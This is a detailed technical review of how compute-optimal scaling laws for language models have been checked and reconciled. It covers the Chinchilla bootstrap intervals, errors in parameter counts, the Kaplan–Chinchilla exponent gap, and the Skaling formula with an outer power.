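Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the width of the same 80% interval for their own estimate. For a normal distribution, this width is 2 × 1.28 standard errors. With the standard error rounded to 0.02, it is about 0.05, or 50 times the published width of 0.001.

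Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. The refit used 240 runs, so the narrower interval would need 600,000. The first version of the replication gives the calculation as 240 × 2,116, or about 508,000. 2,116 is 46², and 46 is the ratio of the interval widths if the standard error stays at 0.018.

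Neither total accounts for how Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data, which was to refit to random subsets containing 80% of it. If they drew each subset without replacement, as their description suggests, any two subsets share most of their runs, and the estimates vary only half as much as they should. The procedure would then have given a width of about 0.023 even with a perfect optimiser, and the number of runs needed to reach 0.001 would fall to about 130,000, still hundreds of times more than DeepMind had. The same halving would apply to the published ranges for the envelope and IsoFLOP methods, making those too narrow as well.

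Before the cause was known, Besiroglu and colleagues considered whether DeepMind had fitted every loss recorded during training, which could have supplied hundreds of thousands of points. They thought this unlikely because the Chinchilla paper refers to final losses. The extra points would have added much less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring losses on a training curve are almost the same measurement.

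The early stop is enough to explain the narrow range, with no need for extra data. A search that ends soon after it begins will end in nearly the same place for every resample. The spread of the bootstrap estimates then reflects how little the optimiser moves, and gives almost no information about how well the data determine the exponent.

With the refit's standard error, the 80% interval for the exponent is 0.49 to 0.54, which includes 0.50 and excludes both DeepMind's 0.46 and Kaplan's 0.73. The interval is narrow enough to show that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, but too wide for precise extrapolation. For models trained with 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the fit. At exactly 10^26 FLOPs, that range corresponds to models of 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters, and the refit's constants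 give about 16 tokens per parameter.

This range covers only the error from a limited sample of runs. It depends on the additive formula holding far beyond the data, and other formulas that fit the same runs about as well can give different predictions there.

### Putting the five runs back

Besiroglu and colleagues also fitted all 245 runs, including the five with the least training data per parameter:

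| Constant | 240 runs | 245 runs | Standard error with 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.89 | 0.044 |
| A | 482 | 463 | 145 |
| B | 2,085 | 12,530 | 61,650 |
| α | 0.348 | 0.345 | 0.018 |
| β | 0.366 | 0.452 | 0.054 |

The parameter term hardly changes, but the data term becomes much steeper. The five runs have very high losses and very few tokens, so the formula can fit them better only if the loss from limited training rises quickly as D shrinks. A steeper curve also falls faster as D grows, and the estimated loss from limited training at a trillion tokens drops from 0.085 nats to 0.047. Five small runs out of 245 almost halve the estimate for models trained on far more text than any run in the data, even though the Huber loss limits each run's influence.

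The team concludes that its main findings are unchanged. This is true for DeepMind's constants, which still fit significantly worse, but harder to accept for the allocation. The paper prints an exponent of 0.512 for this fit, the same as in its main table, but the fit's coefficients give 0.452/(0.345 + 0.452) = 0.567. With the reported standard error of 0.032, that is about two standard errors above 0.50.

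The paper also says that the fit to all 245 runs implies 25.6 tokens per parameter. The fit's constants give this ratio only at about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, near the bottom of the range that DeepMind tested. The ratio falls to 15 at 10^21 FLOPs and to 6 at Gopher's budget, where the best model would have 123 billion parameters.

It is reasonable to leave these runs out because they are far from the allocation that any of DeepMind's three methods recommends, and a formula meant for finding the best allocation need not describe them. But similar ratios occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues list MT-NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter. The team also decided to drop the runs after seeing the losses, and the agreement with 20 tokens per parameter at large budgets depends on that decision. It is safer to set a limit in advance,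 for example by excluding every run below one token per parameter, and to report how the recommended allocation changes with the limit.

### A second extraction in 2026

The wide interval might still have come from reading losses off a colour bar. To test this, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) extracted 115 IsoFLOP runs from a different plot, which shows each run's loss on an ordinary vertical axis and uses colour only for the compute budget.

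Their method reads the coordinates directly from the PDF. Converting the file to SVG first, as Besiroglu and colleagues did, can discard some of the stored digits. The program then works out each axis's scale from its tick marks and labels, and this step limits the accuracy. The error is typically between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the axis's range. For losses, that is several times smaller than the error from reading the colour bar. The method was tested on figures whose data are public. In one test, the points recovered from a plot of the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record matched the official series to about 0.05% of the range.

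Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the 115 runs gives an allocation exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the published width. The 2024 refit's interval was 0.046 wide. The close match is partly luck, because halving the number of runs should widen an interval by about 1.4 times and the two teams resampled differently. Even so, the result rules out coarse colours as the source of the uncertainty, though it cannot rule out problems in the training runs, since both extractions start from the same experiments.

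Sun and Xiao also found that the interval shrank to roughly the published width when they started the search for each resample from the fit to the full data, a common shortcut known as a warm start.

A warm start alone should not produce such a narrow interval. If a search continues until it reaches a minimum, its starting point matters only when there are several local minima. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap, but their optimiser came very close to the minimum and their interval was wide. The more likely explanation is that a warm start causes the problem when combined with a loose stopping rule. The search begins near a good fit, meets the rule almost at once and returns nearly the same constants every time. This is compatible with Borgeaud's account, and the remedy for both is to ensure that every refit converges and to start a few from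 elsewhere to see whether they reach the same constants.

### How many parameters the models had

The checks so far took the model sizes from DeepMind's plots. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, asked whether those sizes were right. An appendix to the Chinchilla paper lists 50 models with their parameter counts and dimensions, so anyone can recalculate the counts. The standard formula for a transformer of this kind is

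N = V × d + layers × (4 × d × k × h + 2 × d × f),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, d the width of the network, k the size of each attention head, h the number of heads and f the width of the feed-forward layers. The first term is the embedding table. The 4 stands for the four matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another.

For the smallest model, with 8 layers and a width of 512, the formula gives 42 million parameters, and the paper reports 44 million. The two counts disagree for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the 4 with a 5, the formula matched the reported counts for 44 of the 50 models, and the largest difference fell to 8.7%.

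DeepMind's models represent the positions of tokens relative to one another, using a scheme that adds one more matrix of this size to each layer, which would explain the fifth matrix. If this is its source, the reported counts are right, and the standard formula describes a slightly different network.

The six remaining mismatches look like errors in the listed dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues' copy of the table lists 20 layers for the model reported to have 1,266 million parameters. The formula with the fifth matrix gives 1,156 million for 20 layers and 1,265 million for 22. For four of the other models, adding or removing one or two layers also brings the result within a million parameters of the reported count. For the last, using 32 attention heads instead of 36 brings it within 0.3%.

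The 15.2% figure also comes from the 1,266-million-parameter model. If that model had 22 layers, the standard formula's result would differ from its reported parameter count by only about 7%. The real ambiguity is therefore probably between 5% and 8% for every model, which is much less troubling than an error that varies widely between models.

Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula with each of the three sets of parameter counts, using the code from the 2024 replication. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 1.2 tokens per parameter with the reported counts, 1.0 with the five-matrix formula and 0.6 with the standard formula. They suggest that the flatter trend from the standard formula strengthens the case for a constant ratio, but say the uncertainty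 is too large for strong conclusions. If the fifth matrix is real, that flatter trend results from a wrong parameter count and doesn't support a constant ratio.

### Which counting errors would matter

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, and refitted the formula each time.

An error of the same percentage in every parameter count hardly affects the exponents. If every count is too high by a factor c, the fitted A is multiplied by c^α, and the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is divided by about c at every compute budget. Counts that are all 7% too high therefore lower the ratio by about 7%. The unmarked axis in the 2024 extraction could cause such an error, because a constant shift on a logarithmic axis multiplies every model size by the same number.

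**An error that grows with model size.** This test stretched or squeezed the range of model sizes around its geometric mean by raising each model's ratio to that mean to a power s. The fitted α became almost exactly α/s, as theory predicts. Even a modest distortion, with s at 1.1 and the refit's other values unchanged, raises the allocation exponent from 0.513 to 0.536, an increase larger than the exponent's standard error.

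**Random errors.** Multiplying each model's parameter count by a random factor widened the intervals, lowered α and raised the recommended number of tokens per parameter. A fit that treats noisy model sizes as exact tends to understate how much size matters, so more runs with the same noise would not remove the bias.

The authors shifted every model's parameter count by the same amount, up to 40 million in either direction. A shift of 40 million is trivial for a model with 16 billion parameters, but it nearly doubles the smallest model's count of 42 million or reduces it to almost zero. Between the largest subtraction and the largest addition, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.57 to 1.90 nats, while B and β showed no clear trend.

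If β stays at 0.366, those values of α give allocation exponents of 0.65 and 0.43. With every tenfold increase in compute, the best number of tokens per parameter halves under the first exponent and rises by more than a third under the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizeable errors and that practitioners can rely on them. That is fair for the errors likely to be in DeepMind's table, which are small and nearly proportional, but too general for the method as a whole. The experiments changed only the parameter counts and did not test the measured losses or the additive formula. Even so, the fourth distortion changed the advice completely.

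A fixed error in the parameter counts distorts the fitted relation between size and loss almost entirely through the small models. A study can limit the distortion by including fewer very small models, or check for it by refitting without the smallest ones to see whether the exponent changes. Subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every model raises the allocation exponent towards Kaplan's 0.73. This may help explain Kaplan's result, since Kaplan and colleagues trained many very small models and left the embedding table out of their counts.

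## Why the two studies reached different exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues pointed first to the learning rate, which had barely begun to fall when the OpenAI team read many of its losses. Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap between the exponents, 0.73 and 0.50. Both put more weight on the fact that the OpenAI team left the embedding table out of model size and compute, which distorts the results for small models. One also attributes part of the gap to a warmup that was too long for short runs.

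### The learning-rate hypothesis

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the OpenAI team underestimated what a model can achieve with little data because it measured the loss of short runs before the learning rate had come down. At small compute budgets, this error would favour small models trained for longer. If the error shrank at larger budgets, the fitted line of best model size against budget would be too steep.

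The Chinchilla paper's tests showed that a learning-rate schedule much longer than the run raises the final loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. If the loss rose by 0.05 nats on every run at a given budget, the same model size would still have the lowest loss. For the schedule to explain the different exponents, the increase must differ between small and large models.

The learning-rate schedule hardly differed between the best runs at each compute budget. When Porian and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment, none of these runs used more than 10 billion tokens. At that point, the OpenAI team's 131-billion-token cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Stopping before the rate had fallen further may still have hurt some model sizes more than others, but only an experiment can show by how much.

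Hoffmann and colleagues had the data for such a test, because they had trained each model size on four schedules of different lengths. They could have repeated the envelope analysis with only the longest run of each size and checked whether the exponent rose above 0.50, but the paper reports no such analysis.

Hoffmann et al. also pointed to a difference in model size. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, so a study of small models would find a larger exponent. This suggestion has held up better than the first, although much of the slowdown comes from how the OpenAI team counted parameters.

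### How leaving out the embedding table bends the line

The OpenAI models use the embedding table at both the input and the output. Looking up one row for each input token takes almost no arithmetic, but scoring every token in the vocabulary at the output requires multiplying by the whole table, which takes as much compute per parameter as any other layer. Kaplan and colleagues list the compute for the output step in their table of operations but leave it out of the total.

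Pearce and Song asked what the OpenAI team would have found if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert one parameter count into the other. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters outside the table, N, grows as the cube of the width, while the table grows only as the width. The total is then N_T = N + ωN^(1/3). Fitting this to the list of Chinchilla models gave ω = 47,491.
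2. Put N_T into the Chinchilla formula, but calculate the number of tokens as D = C/(6N), with the table left out of both N and C.
3. Simulate training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters outside the table, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
4. Find the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit a power law to the sizes, as in the envelope method.

The simulated exponent is 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The corresponding exponents for total parameters are 0.46 and 0.51. Changing which parameters are counted and the range of model sizes is therefore enough to produce an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73 from a formula that gives about 0.5 for total parameters.

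The reason is easiest to see at the two extremes. In a very large model the table is negligible, so the exponent is β/(α+β) as usual. In a very small model the table is nearly everything, and N_T grows only as N^(1/3). The loss from limited size then falls as N^(−α/3), so α/3 replaces α and the exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76 with the refitted constants. In between, N_T starts to grow faster with N, and the best size briefly grows almost in proportion to compute. The formula that Pearce and Song derive for the local slope gives these values:

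| Parameters outside the table | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |

The relation is thus not a power law over this range, so the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which sizes the study includes.

The simulation applies the Chinchilla formula to models far smaller than those it was fitted to. The smallest simulated model has about 440,000 parameters in total, a hundredth of the size of the smallest Chinchilla model, and nearly three-quarters of the simulated range (on a logarithmic scale) lies below the smallest Chinchilla model. The closer match, 0.74, also comes from the constants that were made inaccurate by the early stop. And the value of ω is based on DeepMind's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For the OpenAI vocabulary and position embeddings, the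 same reasoning gives about 77,000. With that value, the embedding table makes up half the model when there are 21 million parameters outside the table, rather than 10 million. The simulation shows that a difference in how parameters are counted can create a gap of the right size, but the agreement to within a few hundredths is partly luck.

Pearce and Song then trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total, on text from books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. These models are an extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an embedding table of width 16 has 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest model must have consisted almost entirely of embeddings.

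The paper used the same small models to test the learning-rate hypothesis. With the best learning rate for each size and no decay, the exponent was 0.49. With one cosine run per size, as in the OpenAI study, it was 0.46, and with six cosine runs of different lengths, as in the DeepMind study, it was 0.49. The exponent was therefore slightly higher with six cosine runs than with one, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have expected it to be lower. Using one learning rate for all sizes had a larger effect and gave an exponent of 0.58. The paper reports no intervals for these values, so differences of 0.03 may be noise.

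Later studies also found that the exponent depends on which parameters are counted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the discrepancy by including or excluding embedding parameters in two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) studied networks whose units send all-or-nothing signals. These models have separate input and output tables, which together make up 15% to 67% of the parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.75 with neither table counted, 0.62 with only the output table counted and 0.56 with both. The compute budgets stayed fixed and only the measure of model size changed, so this is not quite the OpenAI convention, but it shows how much that choice alone can change the exponent.

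### Why the loss also seemed to fall more slowly with compute

The two studies also differ on how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as C^−0.057 at a fixed batch size. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor E falls as C^−0.155 with the original constants and C^−0.178 with the refitted ones. Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated curves, again leaving the embedding table out of compute, and got C^−0.066 and C^−0.069, which are much closer to Kaplan's result.

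Much of the difference arises because the Kaplan fit has no term for the irreducible loss, E. If only the loss above E follows a power law, the slope of the total loss L on logarithmic axes is the power law's exponent multiplied by (L − E)/L. At a loss of 3 nats, with E at 1.82, this factor is 0.39, which reduces an exponent of 0.178 to 0.070. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent less than half its proper value.

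In the simulation, the formula without a loss floor fits the small models well when compute excludes the embedding table. Pearce and Song suggest this may be why the OpenAI team chose the simpler formula. Omitting that compute helped straighten the line, so a good straight-line fit over many orders of magnitude was weak evidence that the loss had no floor.

### Correcting the OpenAI setup one change at a time

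Porian and colleagues started with the OpenAI setup and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. Their 16 models had 5 million to 901 million parameters, including the output layer but not the input embedding table. They measured the best model size at 12 compute budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly the scale of the OpenAI study. At each budget they interpolated the loss between model sizes and took the size with the lowest loss, then repeated this with random noise added to the losses to estimate the uncertainty.

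They did everything on two datasets. OpenWebText2 comes from pages shared on Reddit, like the OpenAI data, and RefinedWeb comes from a general crawl of the web, like about half of DeepMind's. These are the exponents, with 95% intervals:

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI setup | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.90) | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.72) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.72) |
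| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) |
| Matched cosine decay as well | 0.57 (0.54 to 0.61) | 0.57 (0.56 to 0.59) |
| Settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.54) | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.50) |

The last row keeps the first two corrections but returns to a constant learning rate after warmup. Results from the two datasets agree closely at every step, so the choice of text probably did not cause much of the original disagreement.

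**The output layer.** The OpenAI count leaves out the output layer. The smallest model has 5.2 million parameters with that layer and 0.33 million without it, so the count omits 94% of the model's compute. For the largest model it omits 8%. The models span a factor of 2,500 in size without the output layer and only 174 with it. Small models therefore appeared to need far less compute than they did, and they seemed to be the best choice at compute budgets that were large enough to train larger ones.

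The OpenAI team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which is a small part of a full run but too long for a short one. At about 15 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the corrected experiments favour, a run with less than 10^18 FLOPs would end before the warmup did. Seven of the 12 budgets are below that limit. At those budgets, a model does better if it is small enough to finish the warmup, so the measured best size is too low and the best number of tokens too high. This bias disappears at larger budgets, which makes the line of best size against compute steeper. Porian and colleagues point out that a plot in the OpenAI paper shows signs of the problem, since the best number of steps at many budgets is close to 3,000 or below it.

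They propose warming up for as many tokens as the model has parameters. The exact length matters little as long as the warmup does not take up most of the run. When they trained a 108-million-parameter model on 2.1 billion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.02 nats of the best for warmups from a quarter of the proposed length to eight times it, and was about 0.06 nats worse at 16 times.

Next, they added learning-rate decay. They trained seven model sizes at each compute budget, each with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak exactly at the end of the run. The exponent fell by about 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted a fall, but this one covers less than a tenth of the distance from 0.84 to 0.50, and the intervals with and without decay overlap or touch.

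**Batch size and learning rate.** With a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, the best models at the smallest budgets train for only a few hundred steps. To find better settings, the team made 642 runs with six model sizes up to 221 million parameters and fitted power laws to the best batch size and learning rate. The smallest model then used batches of about 41,000 tokens and the largest about 1.3 million. Small batches also required a change to β₂, which controls how far back the optimizer averages past gradients. At the usual value of 0.95, small models did poorly with small batches, which hid the trend that smaller models do best with smaller batches.

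With these settings, the exponent was close to 0.50, and the best model size extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's size. Porian and colleagues conclude that careful decay is not essential to the Chinchilla law, since they recovered the law without decay, and they describe the hypothesis as disproved. That description is fair if the hypothesis is that decay caused most of the gap. Decay could still have a small effect, because the paper reports no experiment with both tuned settings and matched decay. If decay lowered the exponent by another 0.03 in such an experiment, the result would be 0.47 or 0.49.

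The hypothesis was partly right if it covered the whole learning-rate schedule, which includes warmup as well as decay. Porian and colleagues think Hoffmann and colleagues meant only decay, because Hoffmann's experiment kept the warmup fixed.

Learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially in these experiments, and by more at larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that losses from the middle of a long schedule are too high, but they wrongly assumed that this error would also distort the estimate of the best model size.

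The tuning could have favoured models near the Chinchilla ratio, because the team trained every model in the search on 20 tokens per parameter. To estimate the effect, they used losses from earlier in the same runs to work out which settings would have been best at lower ratios. They found that ideal settings would have moved the exponent by less than 0.032, and further from the OpenAI value. This check covers only models up to 220 million parameters and budgets up to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. The team had no data for ratios between 20 and 30, so they assumed that the effect there mirrors the one below 20. The check makes a large bias in the exponent unlikely, but doesn't rule out one of a few hundredths.

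### How 0.88 became 0.73

The first row of the table corresponds to the OpenAI team's exponent of 0.88, not the 0.73 they got after correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.72 on RefinedWeb when they used tuned settings instead of that correction, but kept the long warmup and left out the output layer.

Batch size cannot explain much of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50, because the published 0.73 already allowed for it. The remaining causes are the output layer and the warmup, and correcting both took the exponent from 0.72 to 0.50 in the tuned runs. Lists that name three causes apply to the gap between 0.50 and 0.88, the exponent before the batch-size adjustment.

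### Where the two accounts differ

Both papers find that omitting the output layer's compute matters most and that learning-rate decay matters little. They also agree on the arithmetic of the main correction but describe it differently. Pearce and Song add the embedding table to the parameter count, while Porian and colleagues add the output layer. These are the same parameters in a model that uses one table for both the embedding and the output layer, as the OpenAI models did. Porian and colleagues' description gives a better reason for counting them, because the table's compute comes from the output step.

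The two accounts disagree about the warmup. Pearce and Song get from 0.51 to 0.78 just by changing how parameters are counted, which leaves no difference for the warmup to explain. In the step-by-step experiment, the output layer contributes 0.13 to 0.17 of the difference in exponents and the warmup another 0.10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combines the two accounts and lists small models, uncounted embeddings and a constant warmup as causes.

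Part of this disagreement comes from the order of the corrections, because the effect of each one depends on which others have already been made. In the limit of very small models, leaving out the embedding table raises an exponent of 0.50 to 0.75, but it raises one of 0.70 only to 0.875. Porian and colleagues measured the effect of the output layer while the other faults were still present, so they found a smaller shift than the simulation produces. Because both numbers depend on the order, neither measures the share of the gap that counting caused.

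One experiment could separate the accounts: four combinations of counting and warmup, all with tuned settings. Porian and colleagues report two of them for RefinedWeb:

| | Long warmup | Short warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer left out | 0.72 | not reported |
| Output layer counted | not reported | 0.50 |

For the upper right cell, Pearce and Song's method predicts about 0.77, if both loss exponents are 0.35 and the best ratio is 15 tokens per parameter. That is higher than the 0.72 measured with both faults. Either the Chinchilla formula gives too large an effect for tiny models, or a long warmup makes no difference once the output layer is left out of the count. A result near 0.72 in that cell would mean the counting explains nearly all of the difference, and one near 0.6 would mean the warmup was about equally important. The team released the data behind its analyses, including training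 losses recorded every 20 steps, so filling in both cells should need only a recount of existing runs.

No such test is possible on the original runs because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* notes, the OpenAI data are not public. That paper instead uses 238 data points from the runs of Porian and colleagues. The two reconciliations show that these faults can produce the published exponent in runs much like OpenAI's.

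### Checks for anyone fitting small runs

All of these faults shrink with scale. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. Researchers with small budgets therefore have the most need to check for these faults.

The compute count should include the output layer. Whether the parameter count N should include a separate input table is less clear, because looking up a row takes almost no compute. Porian and colleagues leave it out. Given the widths of their models and about 15 tokens per parameter, including it would lower their exponent from 0.50 to roughly 0.44, so their close match with Chinchilla depends partly on this choice. It is sensible to fit the exponent both ways. If the two answers differ by more than the confidence interval, the models are too small to extrapolate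 the exponent safely.

Converting an old result to a new parameter count only partly corrects its exponent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes points from earlier laws that excluded embeddings, converts them to total parameters and compute with Pearce and Song's formula, and refits the exponents. But the points still describe the models that looked best under the old count, and the small models among them have far more tokens than they would at the true optimum. In the example above, converting the points would lower the exponent from 0.77 only to about 0.69, not to 0.50. For anyone who has the original runs, it is better to compare the models again at equal total compute.

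One can check the warmup by comparing its length with the best number of training tokens at each budget. After the correction by Porian and colleagues, the best run was always at least five times as long as the warmup. Their rule, a warmup of one token per parameter, is a reasonable start but may not suit every learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) finds that the best warmup depends on the peak learning rate and is neither a fixed length nor a fixed share of the run. A short warmup is often best at low peak rates, while at high rates the best length grows with the run, so warmup length and peak rate need tuning together.

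Batch size needs the same attention. If the smallest models train for only a few hundred steps, their batches are probably too large, and smaller batches may need a higher β₂. The search for good settings used 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPs, more than the 1.5 × 10^20 used by one scaling experiment with a constant learning rate. The team later estimated that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, with about a fourteenth of the search's compute.

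A constant learning rate is good enough for estimating the allocation exponent, and it uses about half the compute of separate cosine runs because one run supplies losses for many budgets. However, it is poorly suited to predicting the loss of a final model trained with learning-rate decay.

Another warning sign is a fit to the lowest losses at smaller budgets that fails to predict those at larger ones. Poor settings at small scale are a likely cause. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest losses in each of their experiments, and only the fit from the experiment with tuned settings extrapolated well. A 901-million-parameter model trained with 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, about three times the largest budget in that fit, reached a loss of 2.94 nats, in line with the trend.

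Refitting with fewer budgets also helps show how uncertain an exponent is. Saunders and colleagues got 0.454 from two budgets, 0.537 from three and 0.556 from all four. Changing the random seeds moved the exponent by less than 0.01, so repeated runs alone would have made their result look far more certain than it was.

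## Whether the additive formula is the right one

The checks so far corrected the constants in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β but kept the formula. Using it means assuming that the loss has a floor, that the loss above that floor follows power laws in model size and training tokens, and that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues took the last assumption from theory about simpler problems, and several recent sets of training runs contradict it.

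### What an outer power changes

Kaplan's formula for L(N, D) does not make this assumption, because it raises the sum of its two terms to a power. Suppose the amount of text grows from 2 billion to 20 billion tokens:

| Model size | Kaplan, 2 billion tokens | Kaplan, 20 billion tokens | Reduction | Reduction by the refitted Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.87 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
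| 10 billion | 2.57 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The two formulas define N and D differently, so only the contrast between the rows matters. In Kaplan's formula, the data term falls from 9,000 to 900 for both models. The size term is about 19,200 for the small model, so the sum of the two terms drops by less than a third. For the large model, the size term is only 640, so the sum drops by 84%. The loss is this sum raised to the power 0.103, so it falls more for the large model.

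This formula has drawbacks too. Two constants, α_N and α_D, determine all three of its powers, so the effects of size, data and their interaction cannot be fitted separately. It also has no constant E, so the predicted loss goes to zero as model and dataset grow. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues mention a version with a free outer power, which they rejected because it needs an extra constant and does not make the penalty for limited data shrink as 1/D. Their allocation advice does not depend on the outer power, since it came from L(N, S), in which the terms are added.

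### The Skaling law

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, work done at Meta, proposed a formula that keeps Chinchilla's floor and separate exponents but frees the outer power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

This formula reduces to Chinchilla's when k = 1 and to Kaplan's when β = 1 and E = 0. If k is between 0 and 1, extra text helps a large model more than a small one, and extra parameters help more when there is plenty of text. An additive formula fitted to such data makes systematic errors towards the edges of the data. It predicts too low a loss for a small model trained on a lot of text or a large model trained on little, and too high a loss when the model and the dataset are both large.

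Before fitting a scaling formula, the team looked for this interaction in the runs themselves. They fitted curved surfaces to small groups of neighbouring runs and used them to estimate the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra text changes with model size. This derivative is zero for any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D. The estimates were mostly negative, as a k below one implies. But estimating second derivatives magnifies noise, so how well each formula predicts unseen runs is better evidence.

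With the outer power, the predicted loss always falls as N or D grows. A more obvious remedy, adding an interaction term G/(N^μ D^ν) to the Chinchilla formula, would not guarantee this. G would have to be negative to match the data, and the formula could then predict that a larger model does worse when text is scarce.

The team used two sets of runs. One comes from a 2025 study called Farseer and has 404 runs, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The other, SK-Grid, is Meta's own set of about 130 runs, with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The comparison included Farseer's own formula, which has nine constants and lets the data term's size and exponent vary with N. These are the average errors on held-out runs, as a percentage of the loss:

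| Runs held out | Additive | Farseer formula | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer: inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| Farseer: larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer: more text | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer: far beyond both ranges | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid: inside the fitted range | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| SK-Grid: larger models | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| SK-Grid: more text | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
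| SK-Grid: far beyond both ranges | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Skaling is the most accurate formula in every row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain for the largest runs. Only seven Farseer runs and three SK-Grid runs lie far beyond both ranges, and the three formulas are almost equally accurate on those seven Farseer runs.

Part of the additive formula's error also comes from a poor estimate of E. The team tried fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels out, and calculating E afterwards. On the far Farseer runs, this cut the additive formula's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the 1.55% for Skaling fitted the same way. But the additive formula's error rose to 2.61% on Farseer runs with more text, and was still 3.67% on the far SK-Grid runs.

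The fitting objective may also have disadvantaged the additive formula. Videau and colleagues set the Huber threshold δ to 0.05, 50 times the Chinchilla value, so the objective penalizes errors of one or two percent by their square. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that larger thresholds made the additive formula predict large runs poorly.

The paper's most striking contrast between the two formulas needs more caution. To save compute, the team fitted them only to small models trained on varying amounts of text and to models of varying size trained on little text. Skaling's error on the far SK-Grid runs was then 1.15%, against 14.63% for the additive formula. But A in the additive fit had reached 10,000, the highest value the search allowed, so a wider search might have found a better additive fit. Skaling's A had also reached its limit of 10 million.

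A European group found the same interaction in different data. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 300 billion tokens of filtered web text, using the best learning rate and batch size they found for each combination of model size and amount of text. This makes it less likely that the apparent interaction comes from badly chosen settings at some sizes. When they predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 with the additive formula and 0.0056 with Skaling. They estimated k at 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03, which matches the estimate from the Farseer runs.

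Neither group tested Kaplan's formula, so these results do not show how much Skaling improves on it. Busbridge and colleagues had already used a free outer power in a 2025 study of distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Videau and colleagues, Busbridge's group reported in a footnote that it fitted and extrapolated better than either older formula, but gave no controlled comparison. Mlodozeniec and Frei list two more uses from 2026, by Bethune and colleagues and by Ramapuram and colleagues, both for diffusion models, which produce their output by repeated refinement.

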